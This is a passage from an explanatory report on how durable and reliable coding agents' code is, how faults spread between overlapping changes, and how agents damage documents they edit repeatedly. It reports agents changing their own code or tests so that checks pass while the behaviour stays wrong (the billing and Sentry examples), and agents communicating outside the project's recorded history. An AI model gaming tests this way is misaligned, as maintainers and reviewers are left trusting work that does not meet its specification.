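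Survival analysis uses each line for as long as the study observed it. Here, 90% of lines survive the first month and 90% of those survive the second, which gives 81%. In general, if people modify $d_i$ lines at time $t_i$, out of $n_i$ that were still unmodified and under observation, the estimated share that survives to time $t$ is

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

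To compare two groups, researchers usually report a hazard ratio. Suppose that each day, people modify 2 in every 1,000 surviving lines that a person wrote and 3 in every 1,000 that an agent wrote. The hazard ratio is 3 / 2 = 1.5. After 180 days, about 70% of the human lines and 58% of the agent lines would still be unmodified. A ratio below 1 would mean the agent's lines last longer. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

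### Reverts differ by agent

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each.

| Who wrote the change | Merged pull requests | Share reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents' revert rates were statistically indistinguishable from people's.

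Codex dominates the pooled average for the five agents, as it does throughout AIDev. Projects reverted about 7.7% of all the agents' changes, which looks much better than the human rate. If each agent counts equally, the average is 11.0%, nearly the same as for people.

The good result for Codex may also partly reflect where people used it. Kraishan took the human changes from 810 repositories that also had agent pull requests. All five agents together opened only 9,750 pull requests in those repositories, so at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes came from other projects, which may revert changes less often. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses bad code that people rewrote without calling it a revert, and it could count the revert of somebody else's change to the same file.

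Kraishan measures later activity in commits per 100 changed lines, which favors large changes. Claude Code's changes drew a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 lines, against 5.3 for people's, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines and a person's changed 52. At those sizes, a single later commit would give Claude Code's pull request a score of 0.2 and the person's a score of 1.9.

### Similar survival, more bug fixes

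The least favorable evidence about agents' code comes from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which tracked lines added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 and compared agents' lines with human lines in the same repository. It found no significant difference in how long lines survived before any modification (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), but agents' lines had a higher rate of modifications that fixed something (hazard ratio 1.49, confidence interval 1.05 to 2.12).

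The hazard ratio is above 1 even though a larger share of the agents' lines were still unmodified at the end of the study (75.8%, compared with 65.6% of people's). The agents' lines were younger on average, so people had had less time to change them. The hazard ratio accounts for this and for differences between projects.

The 49% increase in bug fixes amounts to only 13 extra lines per 1,000. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Some of the extra work fell on people, who made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code. In projects where agents had written more of the code, a larger share of the following month's commits were corrections. A ten-percentage-point rise in the agents' share of the code was associated with about 8% higher odds that a commit was corrective.

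Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, found nearly the opposite. They followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in 100 repositories for at least six months. In the first month, agents' files received about half as many commits as people's. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to agents' files and 16.8% of those to people's. Sawada and colleagues caution that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and that some files may not be in use.

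The studies also disagree about security. Xia and Miller's scanner found 1.51 times as many serious weaknesses per line in source code that agents added as in source code that people added. Kraishan's cruder search found at least one suspicious pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, though the figure for Claude Code was 9.5%. Neither tool can confirm that an attacker could exploit what it found.

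### Who repairs agents' code

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that repaired a particular earlier one. They first collected fixes merged within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files, then used a language model, checked against human judgments, to decide which ones corrected the earlier change. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a possible fix but only 4.5% had a verified one.

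The comparison with people was limited to a shorter period that both groups covered. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes and 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (1.10 to 2.39).

The same agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, while people opened 27.4%. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83.2% of the later commits to agents' files, but most later commits aren't repairs, so people could make most of them even if agents fix most of their own bugs.

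The search for fixes may have exaggerated the agents' share of them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked only among the pull requests in their two groups, and the human group was a sample, so they would have missed fixes in human pull requests outside it. People make most of the fixes to human code, so the missing fixes could also have made human changes look more reliable than they were.

### How the choice of measure decides the verdict

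*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed nearly 650,000 lines of code in 215 repositories. Agents' lines lasted longer than human lines in the same repository when each pull request counted equally (hazard ratio 0.83), but the difference was not significant when each line counted equally.

In November 2026, the same three researchers returned to this code in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* and analyzed its survival in 88 ways, using choices other researchers had made. They separated Devin, which takes on whole tasks, from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees.

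For the four supervised agents, the choice of analysis changed the size of the result but almost never its direction. The estimated hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of 44 analyses, meaning the agents' code lasted longer than people's, and the difference was significant in 24. Most of this difference came from Copilot, which had a hazard ratio of 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95) when compared with people's code in the same repositories.

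Devin's results depended heavily on the method, as did some results for all the agents combined. The numbers in the table below are hazard ratios unless labeled otherwise.

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| What counts once (Devin) | Each line: 0.90 | Each pull request: 1.19; each hunk, or block of consecutive added lines: 1.56 |
| One huge pull request (Devin) | Included: 0.90 | Left out: 1.42 |
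| Bundled and generated files (Devin) | Kept: 0.39 | Removed: 0.90 |
| Whether lines in one repository are independent evidence (Devin) | Yes: modified sooner in 15 of 22 analyses | No: modified sooner in 3 of 22 |
| Pooled or separate agents, within repositories | Pooled: 0.92 | Copilot: 0.65; Devin: 1.06 |
| How to recognize bug fixes (all agents) | Mostly keywords: 0.68 | Language models: 1.37 |
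| What counts as maintaining agents' code | Any commit that modifies it: people make 87.7% | Only verified fixes, as in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues: the same agent makes 69.6% |

Most of these are changes in the best estimate and would not count as findings by themselves. In the first three rows, only the figure for hunks is statistically significant once the analysis accounts for lines in the same repository changing together.

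The results in the first two rows have the same cause. One Devin pull request added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the data, and projects had modified only 4.8% of them by the end of 2025. When every line counts equally, this pull request makes Devin's code look durable. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab give a simpler example in their earlier paper. If one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches, people have modified 91% of the lines but the code of only 1% of the pull requests. The second figure is more useful to a maintainer who wants to know what to expect from the next pull request.

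Generated files distort the comparison in a similar way. Projects often store files that a tool builds from other code, and each build replaces the whole file. Most of the generated lines in the data came from one file in a human pull request, so including them made people's code look far less durable than it was.

How certain the results appear depends most on whether each line is treated as independent evidence. Reformatting 10,000 lines in one commit is one decision, but a simple analysis counts it as 10,000 separate events. For Devin, treating each line as independent gave a confidence interval from 0.88 to 0.91. Accounting for the fact that lines in the same repository can change together widened it to between 0.43 and 1.89. Three analyses still found that Devin's code was modified sooner, which is about what the researchers got by shuffling the labels at random.

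These results also don't show that Devin's code lasts as long as people's. Only 31 repositories contained code from both, so a comparison within repositories would miss any difference smaller than about threefold.

Comparing agents with people across different projects can also show a difference that disappears when both work in the same projects. According to the reanalysis, Popescu and colleagues found that human commits kept all their added lines more often than commits by any agent they studied. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab applied a similar design to their own data, Claude Code and Devin did worse than people across all projects, but neither differed significantly from people in the same projects.

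Bug fixes are hard to count accurately. One commit message in the data began with "fix:", but the commit restyled 128 lines of Devin's code to satisfy a formatting check. Keyword rules classified it as a bug fix, while two of three language models classified it as an improvement. In their earlier paper, the researchers found that a careless search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits. This raised the apparent share of preventive maintenance on agents' code from 3.9% to 29.7%.

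Xia and Miller's finding about corrective maintenance is therefore less secure than it first appears, but the reanalysis doesn't refute it. They classified commits using rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and the results closely matched a person's classifications on a sample of 100 commits. The reanalysis produced a similar estimate, 1.37, when it used language models, but neither that nor its keyword-based estimate of 0.68 was statistically significant.

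The findings on who maintains agents' code are firmer. People made most of the later changes to Devin's code by every measure, while agents made between 5.7% and 29.9%, depending on the unit and the time period. When an agent modified agents' code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it. Devin typically made these follow-up changes within three days. In a sample of 20 such commits, 14 continued the original work, so a quick second change doesn't necessarily mean that the first one failed.

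### Old agents, easy tasks and hidden AI use

All of these studies except Xia and Miller's take their agent pull requests from AIDev, so they describe the agents of mid-2025. Today's agents are better but also get larger tasks, so the rate of trouble per change could have risen or fallen. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026, so old agents alone probably don't explain their less favorable result.

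People may also give agents the easier jobs. *Will It Survive?* partly tested this by comparing changes of the same type, such as bug fixes, within the same repository. The four supervised agents' code still lasted longer, with a hazard ratio of 0.77. But changes of the same type can differ in difficulty, since correcting a typo in an error message and repairing a rare crash are both bug fixes. The studies also follow only merged changes, which leaves out the agents' worst work if reviewers rejected it.

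The code labeled as human is not purely human either. The reanalysis checked a sample of 200 supposedly human pull requests and estimated that 5.5% showed signs of AI use that AIDev had missed. It couldn't detect AI use that left no trace. Hidden AI use usually makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose 4% of agents' changes and 2% of people's need repair, but agents wrote 30% of the changes labeled as human. The "human" rate would then be 2.6%, and agents' changes would seem to need repair about 1.5 times as often as people's, instead of twice as often.

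### Should projects treat agents' changes differently?

The evidence doesn't justify a rule that every agent's change needs more scrutiny than every person's, because the differences between agents and between projects are too large. In one repository in the reanalysis, later commits had modified 17.2% of the supervised agents' lines and 93.2% of people's. In another, the figures were 73.3% for the agents and 1.3% for people, though the agents' figure is based on only 30 lines. Maintainers whose project has enough changes of its own should compare agents and people there before relying on an average from elsewhere.

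Good survival figures for agents' code do not justify reviewing it less. Lines can last because people are afraid to change them, and the two studies that looked most directly for repairs within the same repositories both found more repairs in agents' code than in human code.

The number of changes may matter as much as their quality. At the rates Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, a project that merges 300 human changes a year should expect about 7 to need a fix within a month. If it switches to agents and merges 900, it should expect about 33. Even if agents were as reliable as people, it should expect 21. Since people still do most of the later work on agents' code, a project that plans to triple its output needs to decide who will maintain the added code.

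Two findings could help maintainers decide where to look for problems. Xia and Miller found that a ten-point increase in the share of pull requests a project merged without review was associated with about 6% more modification of agents' lines, relative to people's. This is weak evidence that review helps, because that share and five other project characteristics explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a stronger signal in the number of commits. Within a repository, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a verified fix. If an agent needed many attempts to get a change accepted, a maintainer has good reason to test it again before release.

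## How a fault in one change spreads to others

A follow-up fix usually repairs one earlier change. That is enough if the fault hasn't spread, but other people and agents may have built on the faulty code before anyone noticed. Russo gives a hypothetical example of a fault that remains in the project after the original change is fixed.

### A billing error that survives a revert

A billing program has a file, `period.py`, that determines which days belong to a billing period. Under its specification, a period includes both its first and last day. An agent rewrites `in_period`, the function that checks whether a date falls inside a period, and accidentally excludes the last day. The tests for the rewrite only cover dates in the middle of a month, so they pass, and reviewers miss the mistake.

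Meanwhile, another agent has an open pull request that adds a function, `period_length`, to the same file. Its test requires the length of a period to equal the number of days that `in_period` accepts. After the rewrite merges, this agent updates its branch from the shared version. The test now fails because `period_length` gives 31 days for March, but the faulty `in_period` accepts only 30. The agent makes the test pass by leaving the last day out of `period_length` as well. Reviewers approve the change, and it merges.

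If someone finds the original mistake and reverts the rewrite, `in_period` works again, but `period_length` still gives 30 days for March. A later change that uses `period_length` to calculate charges for part of a month could pick up the error.

Russo divides the episode into five steps:

- Opportunity: the two changes were open at the same time and modified the same file, so they were in contention.
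- Exposure: the second agent updated its branch, and its test ran against the faulty function.
- Incorporation: the agent built the fault into its own function.
- Failed detection: neither the tests nor the reviewers caught this.
- Recovery: someone has to correct both functions.

In this example, the revert would at least make the `period_length` test fail again, so somebody would probably notice. Without such a test, there would be no warning.

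A fault doesn't always spread between changes that are in contention. If the other pull request had only corrected a comment at the top of `period.py`, the two changes would still have been in contention, but the fault couldn't have spread to the comment. A fault can also spread between changes that aren't in contention, such as to a change in another file that calls `in_period`.

### Shared causes and incompatible changes

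Several changes can fail from a shared cause without any fault spreading between them. Suppose five open changes fail their tests because `in_period` is broken. If nobody alters the code in those changes in response, all five will pass once someone repairs the function.

Two changes can also be correct separately and wrong together, like Ana Ruiz's renumbered months and Wei Lin's quarterly report. Merging both creates a fault that was in neither change, and that fault can then spread like any other.

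Maintainers need to know which of these has happened, because a fault that has spread is the hardest to clean up. They can remove a shared cause with one repair, and can usually fix an incompatible pair by adjusting one of the changes. When a fault has spread, they have to find every copy. Records of which agent session wrote each line would help less than they did with Tom Berg's time zone bug, because the copies may come from different agents and sessions.

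### When a fault keeps spreading

Russo models the spread of faults much as epidemiologists model the spread of infections. A change's contention degree, $k$, is the number of other changes it is in contention with. The crossing probability, $q$, is the chance that a fault in one change passes to another along one of these links. A fault crosses only if the agent making the other change is exposed to it and incorporates it, and the project's checks miss it. Suppose exposure happens half the time, an exposed agent incorporates the fault one time in five, and the checks miss 60% of incorporated faults. Then $q$ is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 6%.

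How far the fault travels also depends on how many new links it meets at each step. This is usually more than the average contention degree would suggest, because changes with many links are easier to reach. (For the same reason, most people's friends have more friends than they do.) The mean excess degree, $\kappa$, is the average number of onward links a fault meets after it crosses a link:

$$\kappa = \frac{\langle k^2 \rangle - \langle k \rangle}{\langle k \rangle},$$

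where $\langle k \rangle$ is the mean of $k$ and $\langle k^2 \rangle$ is the mean of $k^2$.

The branching ratio, $R = q\kappa$, is the average number of further changes that each affected change passes the fault to. If $R$ is below 1, the fault dies out after a few steps, but if it is above 1, the fault has some chance of reaching a large share of all the changes. The threshold is therefore a crossing probability of $q = 1/\kappa$, where $R$ equals 1.

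Suppose ten open changes form a ring, each sharing one file with the change before it and another with the change after it. Every change has $k = 2$, which gives $\kappa = (4 - 2)/2 = 1$. The threshold is 100%, so a fault could never sustain its own spread.

Now suppose one of the ten is a large refactoring (a reorganization of existing code) that touches nine modules. Each of the other nine changes modifies a different one of those modules and overlaps only with the refactoring. The refactoring has $k = 9$ and the others have $k = 1$. The mean of $k$ is only 1.8, lower than in the ring, but the mean of $k^2$ is 9. So $\kappa = (9 - 1.8)/1.8 = 4$, and the threshold is 25%. A fault that crosses a link reaches the refactoring half of the time, and from there it can spread along eight more links. Otherwise it reaches a small change and can spread no further.

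A fault couldn't keep spreading for long among these ten changes, because they are all within two links of each other. The formula describes a large, randomly connected network with the same mix of changes. If each affected change in that network passes the fault to $R$ others on average, the expected number of affected changes, including the original, is $1 + R + R^2 + \dots = 1/(1 - R)$, which rises steeply as $R$ approaches 1.

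| Branching ratio $R$ | Crossing probability if $\kappa = 4$ | Expected number of affected changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 22.5% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 24.75% | 100 |

The simple formula slightly overestimates the total for the refactoring network. A fault that starts in a randomly chosen change meets only 1.8 links on average, so at $R = 0.9$ the expected total is about five. Still, a project close to its threshold could go from small incidents to large ones after a slight decline in its reviews.

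### Where agents' changes overlap

Russo calculated thresholds from the history of 33,105 agent pull requests in 2,731 popular repositories in the AIDev data. Most of the repositories had little or no overlap between agents' changes, and the model gave a threshold for only 472 of them.

| Repositories with a threshold | Number | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | 472 | 56% |
| At least 30 agent changes | 127 | 19% |
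| At least 100 agent changes | 29 | 7.5% |

In the typical repository, a fault would keep spreading only if it crossed more than half of the links it met. But agents' work is concentrated in a few busy repositories where this threshold is much lower. Thirteen repositories with thresholds below 5% held 42.5% of all the changes. One company's agent wrote 95.9% of the changes in those thirteen, so this result mostly reflects how people used that agent.

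The thresholds are rough guides to how easily a fault could spread, for several reasons.

- They combine seven months of overlaps. One change had 731 links, although no repository ever had more than 139 agent changes open at once.
- They ignore the order of events. Suppose changes A, B and C edit one file and merge in that order, and only A and B, and then B and C, are open at the same time. If agents pick up faults by updating their branches after a merge, a fault in A can reach B and then C, but a fault in C can't reach either of the others. With $q$ at 50%, a fault that starts in A affects 1.75 changes on average, and one that starts in C affects only itself.
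- They count every kind of file. In the repository with the lowest threshold, 0.35%, 96% of the overlap involved documentation and continuous-integration files. Counting only code would raise its threshold to about 4%.
- They leave out people's changes, which also overlap with agents' changes.

Counting only code has less effect on the overall result, because ten of the thirteen repositories stay below 5% and still hold 41.2% of the changes. The formula seems reasonably accurate for large random networks. In the two largest sizes of simulated networks built to resemble the data, faults began to keep spreading at crossing probabilities 14% to 21% above the predicted threshold. Real repositories could differ in either direction.

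### Nobody has measured the crossing probability

A 5% threshold is alarming if $q$ is 10% but harmless if $q$ is 0.1%. Nobody has measured $q$, so these results show where faults could spread easily, but not that any have spread.

In a pilot with 20 pairs of contending pull requests, Russo tried to measure how a fault in one change spreads to others. Russo planned to rebuild each project as it had been, plant a fault in the lines that one pull request had changed, apply the other pull request, and see whether the project's tests caught the fault. None of the pairs produced a valid trial.

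Three cases couldn't be rebuilt, and in three more the two changes wouldn't combine. Seven had no suitable place to plant a fault, mostly because the modified lines were things like imports and settings. Of the last seven, three had a planted fault that conflicted with the other change, two came from projects whose tests were already failing, and two came from projects with no tests that would run.

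Even a successful pilot would have missed the most important step in the billing example, where the second agent picked up the fault by rewriting its code after a test failed. The pilot replayed old pull requests unchanged, and measuring this step requires agents that can respond. Russo proposes giving live agents a task that depends on a planted fault, then repairing the fault at its source and checking whether a hidden test of the agent's own code still fails. With 120 trials per agent, this experiment would very probably detect a rise in such failures from 5% to 20%.

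### Overloaded reviewers would look similar

If a project's failures jump when its agents open more changes at once, Russo's model could explain the jump, but so could changes arriving faster than reviewers can read them. The software company where each reviewer's load doubled shows that the second explanation is plausible. If overloaded reviewers were the cause, the failures would have little to do with which files the changes shared.

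Two comparisons could help tell these explanations apart. The first is between projects with similar workloads, reviewers and crossing probabilities, but different patterns of overlap. Suppose $q$ is 10% in two such projects, and $\kappa$ is 4 in one and 20 in the other. The branching ratios are then 0.4 and 2, so Russo's model predicts that faults will keep spreading only in the project with more overlap. If overloaded reviewers are the problem, failures should rise at about the same workload in both.

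The second comparison would use projects with similar overlap but different numbers of reviewers. If overload causes the jump in failures, projects with more reviewers should handle more changes before it occurs. Russo's model predicts this only to the extent that extra reviewers lower $q$.

Both explanations could be partly right, since tired reviewers miss more faults and so raise $q$. Examining the failures would also help tell the two apart. Overload should let through many unrelated mistakes, whereas spread should leave copies of one mistake in overlapping changes. Even then, a repeated mistake might not have spread, because two copies of the same agent can make it independently.

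### Agents copy faults from existing code

Russo's model covers only changes that are open at the same time, but agents also learn from merged code, and the evidence for this route is much better. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took 20 places in real C and C++ projects that once had a memory-safety flaw. They removed the code at each place and asked agents to write it again. The task was always the same, but similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or lacked it.

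All five models did worse when the similar code was insecure. The share of attempts that compiled and avoided the known flaw fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain their choices, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed existing code.

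Each new piece of code contained its own copy of the flaw, so fixing the code that the agents imitated would not have fixed the new code. This is good evidence that agents incorporate faults, but it doesn't give a value for $q$, because the researchers deliberately chose places with similar code nearby and no reviewer examined the results. The effect was much smaller in another experiment, where agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to unrelated ones. Insecure neighbors reduced the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points, compared with no neighbors.

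Agents also inherit faults from their own earlier work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 sequences of three tasks built from the histories of Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, starting once from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The share of tasks they solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own changes. In one sequence, an agent split some text into lines incorrectly, then reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed that too.

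Most of the harm came from faults that nobody had repaired. Two-thirds of the projects that agents had already changed were failing tests from earlier tasks that were hidden from the agents. Only 1.9% of the tasks that started from such a project ended with every test passing. But when an agent's earlier work passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, the agent did about as well as it did starting from the developers' code. So a project probably gains more by repairing faults before anyone builds on them than by making agents write code more like people's.

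### Conflicts between agents' changes

Agents working at the same time also interfere with each other in a more visible way, by causing merge conflicts. Git reports a merge conflict when it can't combine two changes, usually because they edit the same lines. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) tested whether agent pull requests that were open at the same time could be merged, using one pair from each of several hundred repositories. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of the pairs from different agents.

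These figures don't show that mixing agents causes conflicts, because the mixed pairs came from a small group of repositories, which may have more conflicts for other reasons. Mixed pairs also made up only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs. About 42% of the conflicts Git reported were over whole files. Either one pull request edited a file that the other deleted, or both created the same file with different contents.

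*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested agents' pull requests against the branch each was supposed to join and found that 27.67% of 107,026 conflicted. The rate was about 10% for changes of around two lines and almost 30% for changes of around 25 lines. The data include only unmerged pull requests, because Git doesn't preserve conflicts that someone resolved before a merge, so the rate for all agents' pull requests could be quite different. Neither study compared agents with people.

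Merge conflicts waste time, but they are fairly safe because Git stops and somebody has to resolve them. Changes that merge cleanly can do more damage. If one change adds a required input to a function and another still calls the function the old way, a build will often catch the problem. Only a good test or a careful reader would catch Ruiz's and Lin's mismatched months. Both studies looked only for conflicts that Git reports, so they missed problems in changes that merged cleanly.

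Resolving a conflict could also help a fault spread, because an agent has to read the other change to combine it with its own, and reading it exposes the agent to any fault in it.

### Changes that stop halfway

Some features need matching changes in several repositories, and an agent can leave the work half finished. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 such tasks. The best combination of model and tool solved 42.5% of them. In 48 of its 69 failures, at least one repository passed all the tests for the new behavior while another did not. A maintainer who checked only the repository that passed would think the work was done.

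The error-tracking company Sentry needed one of its programs to send structured information about a crash to another. An AI agent wrote the sender, the receiver, and the tests to use just a name instead. The tests passed, even though the feature was wrong. As in the billing example, the tests checked that two pieces of code agreed with each other, when they should have checked both against what the project had asked for.

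Assigning an agent one repository at a time doesn't clearly help. On 89 tasks, the same agent solved 36 when it worked on all the repositories together and 32 when it worked on each separately. Working separately sometimes led the agent to make changes it had otherwise forgotten, but it also prevented the agent from checking how related repositories behaved.

### Shared instructions and messages

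Many projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. If someone wrongly writes in this file that billing periods exclude their last day, every agent that reads it may repeat the mistake in its code, and correcting the file won't correct that code. Russo's measure would miss errors that spread this way, because agents that only read a file aren't in contention over it.

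Sun and colleagues found that telling agents to follow the existing structure and style increased the harm from insecure neighboring code. For the model GLM 5.3, the loss rose from 4.5 to 9 percentage points. Warning agents not to copy bugs led to less harm than the style instruction, but it also made them benefit less from good code. These instructions were in individual prompts, and nobody seems to have tested the same wording in a shared file. A maintainer who wants consistent style could name a few well-tested files for agents to imitate.

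Agents that work as a team can also pass on false information in messages. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular systems for running teams of agents by giving one agent an outdated notice about where a project's data was stored. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the false claim, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

How far a false claim spread depended heavily on where it started. In one system, a supervisor exchanged messages with several workers. A false claim that started with the supervisor reached every agent, but the infection rate was only 9.7% when it started with a worker. This fits the idea behind Russo's $\kappa$, that a fault is most dangerous at a point with many onward links. But the rates don't apply directly to pull requests, which can stay open for days, because these agent teams finish a task in minutes.

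Xie and colleagues then added a layer that splits each message into separate claims, checks them, and sends false ones back for correction. When they planted false claims, the layer kept them out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs on average, depending on how strict it was. The strictest setting used about 2.7 times as much text per successful task as the lightest. When the layer checked claims but didn't hold back the false ones, it protected only 3.1% of runs, about the same as no protection. Similarly, a reviewer's warning about a pull request is of little use if other agents can keep building on the flagged change.

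Agents can also communicate in ways that a project's version history doesn't record. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that about 1,200 agents did this in July 2026 through a package server at OpenAI.

### What each remedy changes

In Russo's model, a project can reduce the number of faults that start, the chance that each one crosses to another change, or the number of links a fault can follow. Suppose a busy project has a $\kappa$ of 20 and the earlier example's 6% crossing probability, so $R$ is 1.2. More reliable agents might halve the number of new faults, but $R$ would stay at 1.2 unless those agents were also less likely to copy faults. If better checks missed 30% of incorporated faults instead of 60%, $q$ would fall to 3% and $R$ to 0.6. Halving $\kappa$ by splitting up heavily shared files would reduce $R$ by the same amount.

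| Remedy | What it reduces |
|---|---|
| More reliable agents and clearer tasks | Faults that start |
| Merge queues, which test changes in combination | Faults from incompatible changes |
| Tests based on the specification rather than on other code | $q$, through better detection |
| Asking an agent to explain a failing test before it changes code to match | $q$, through less incorporation |
| Showing reviewers which other open changes overlap | $q$, through better detection |
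| Splitting heavily shared files | $\kappa$ |
| Keeping fewer overlapping changes open at once | $\kappa$ |

Some remedies work against each other. Merging changes quickly can reduce overlap, but it leaves little time to find faults. In the AIDev data, 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes. Agents that update their branches less often are exposed to fewer faults in newly merged code but will probably run into more merge conflicts.

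$\kappa$ is the easiest of these quantities to calculate, because projects already record which files each change modifies. Russo suggests that once someone has measured $q$, a project could hold back new changes whenever the $\kappa$ of its open changes rises above $1/q$.

A lower $\kappa$ doesn't always mean a safer project. Suppose four open changes all overlap with one another and two others overlap with nothing, so $\kappa$ is 2. If the two isolated changes start to overlap with each other, $\kappa$ falls to about 1.7, even though a fault now has one more way to spread. Until someone measures $q$, maintainers would do better to use these records to find the files and open changes with the most overlap, and review those first.

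## Whether methods built for code carry over to documents and designs

In the billing example, reverting the first fault would at least make a test fail, so somebody would probably find the second. A company handbook has no such test. If Ana Ruiz's agent changes the refund period on page 2 from 30 days to 14, but an example on page 9 still shows a customer getting a refund on day 20, the handbook opens and prints normally despite the contradiction.

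Changes to documents are harder to read than changes to code. Git compares files line by line, but a Word file is a compressed bundle of files, so by default Git can report only that the file changed. Word can compare two versions itself, though this helps less if an agent has reworded every paragraph.

Agents tend to rewrite more than necessary, even in code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 repairs by five leading models that worked but changed far more than the bug required. In 63.2% of them, the model had solved the whole task again instead of patching the faulty part. A project's tests can give some assurance that a rewritten function still works, but a person has to compare a rewritten paragraph with the old one.

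Documents often have no gate either, so a salesperson may quote the wrong refund period before anyone reviews the change.

Some documents can use all of these methods from code. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for research papers written in TeX, a text format that a program turns into finished pages. The model must specify the line numbers to replace, and the system accepts the edit only if the paper still compiles and passes checks on its evidence. But a paper can compile even if a citation is attached to the wrong sentence.

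### How live co-editing merges text

When several people type in a Google Doc at once, each person's browser has its own copy, and software has to keep the copies identical. Suppose the text is "cat". Ruiz adds an "s" after the third character, while Berg types "a " at the start. If the software applied Ruiz's edit to Berg's copy unchanged, it would put the "s" after the third character there and produce "a csat".

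Google Docs avoids this with operational transformation, which adjusts each edit for the edits that arrived before it. Berg added two characters before the place where Ruiz typed her "s", so the software moves the "s" two places to the right. Other editors use conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), which give each character a permanent identity. Ruiz's edit then means "put an s after this particular t", wherever the t has moved.

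Both methods guarantee that everyone ends up with the same text once all the edits have arrived. Here that text is "a cats", which nobody wanted, because the software merged the characters correctly but didn't account for their meaning.

People will notice a grammatical error like "a cats" but may miss a contradiction between passages seven pages apart. A single agent can cause such a contradiction even when no one else is editing. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) describes a report in which an agent changed the definition of a delayed flight to one at least 15 minutes late, but the summary and timeline still listed a flight that was 15 minutes late as on time. In another document, an agent correctly changed a payment deadline but dropped the condition that the invoice had to be compliant.

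An agent may also read a document, work for five minutes, and then replace the whole text, deleting whatever Berg typed in the meantime. People rarely edit this way. As a safeguard, Google's programming interface for Docs lets a tool specify which version it read. The tool can ask Google to refuse its edit if the document has changed since, or to merge the edit with the newer changes. Refusal seems safer for an agent that rewrites whole sections.

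*LEDGER* (2026) addresses contradictions between passages by mapping which passages depend on which, so that an agent that changes the refund period can also find the example on page 9 that depends on it. *LEDGER* also warns that errors could spread along the same links, much as faults spread between code changes.

### What DELEGATE-52 measured

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) evaluates 19 models on DELEGATE-52, the most thorough test of what repeated AI editing does to documents. The test uses 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional domains, ranging from accounting and crystallography to recipes and sheet music.

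Checking thousands of edits by hand would be very expensive, so the researchers paired each editing task with one that reverses it. In one example, the model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each kind of expense. In a new session, it receives those files and has to merge them into one ledger in date order, without being told that this reverses an earlier task. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for either step.

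If $s$ is the original document and $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version after $k$ edits, or $k/2$ round trips, the score is

$$RS@k = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

where sim measures how similar their contents are, from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote a different measure for each domain. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms costs nothing, but changing it to 800 grams costs a lot.

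The main experiment chained ten round trips, or 20 edits. These are some of the results, with scores as percentages:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
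| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

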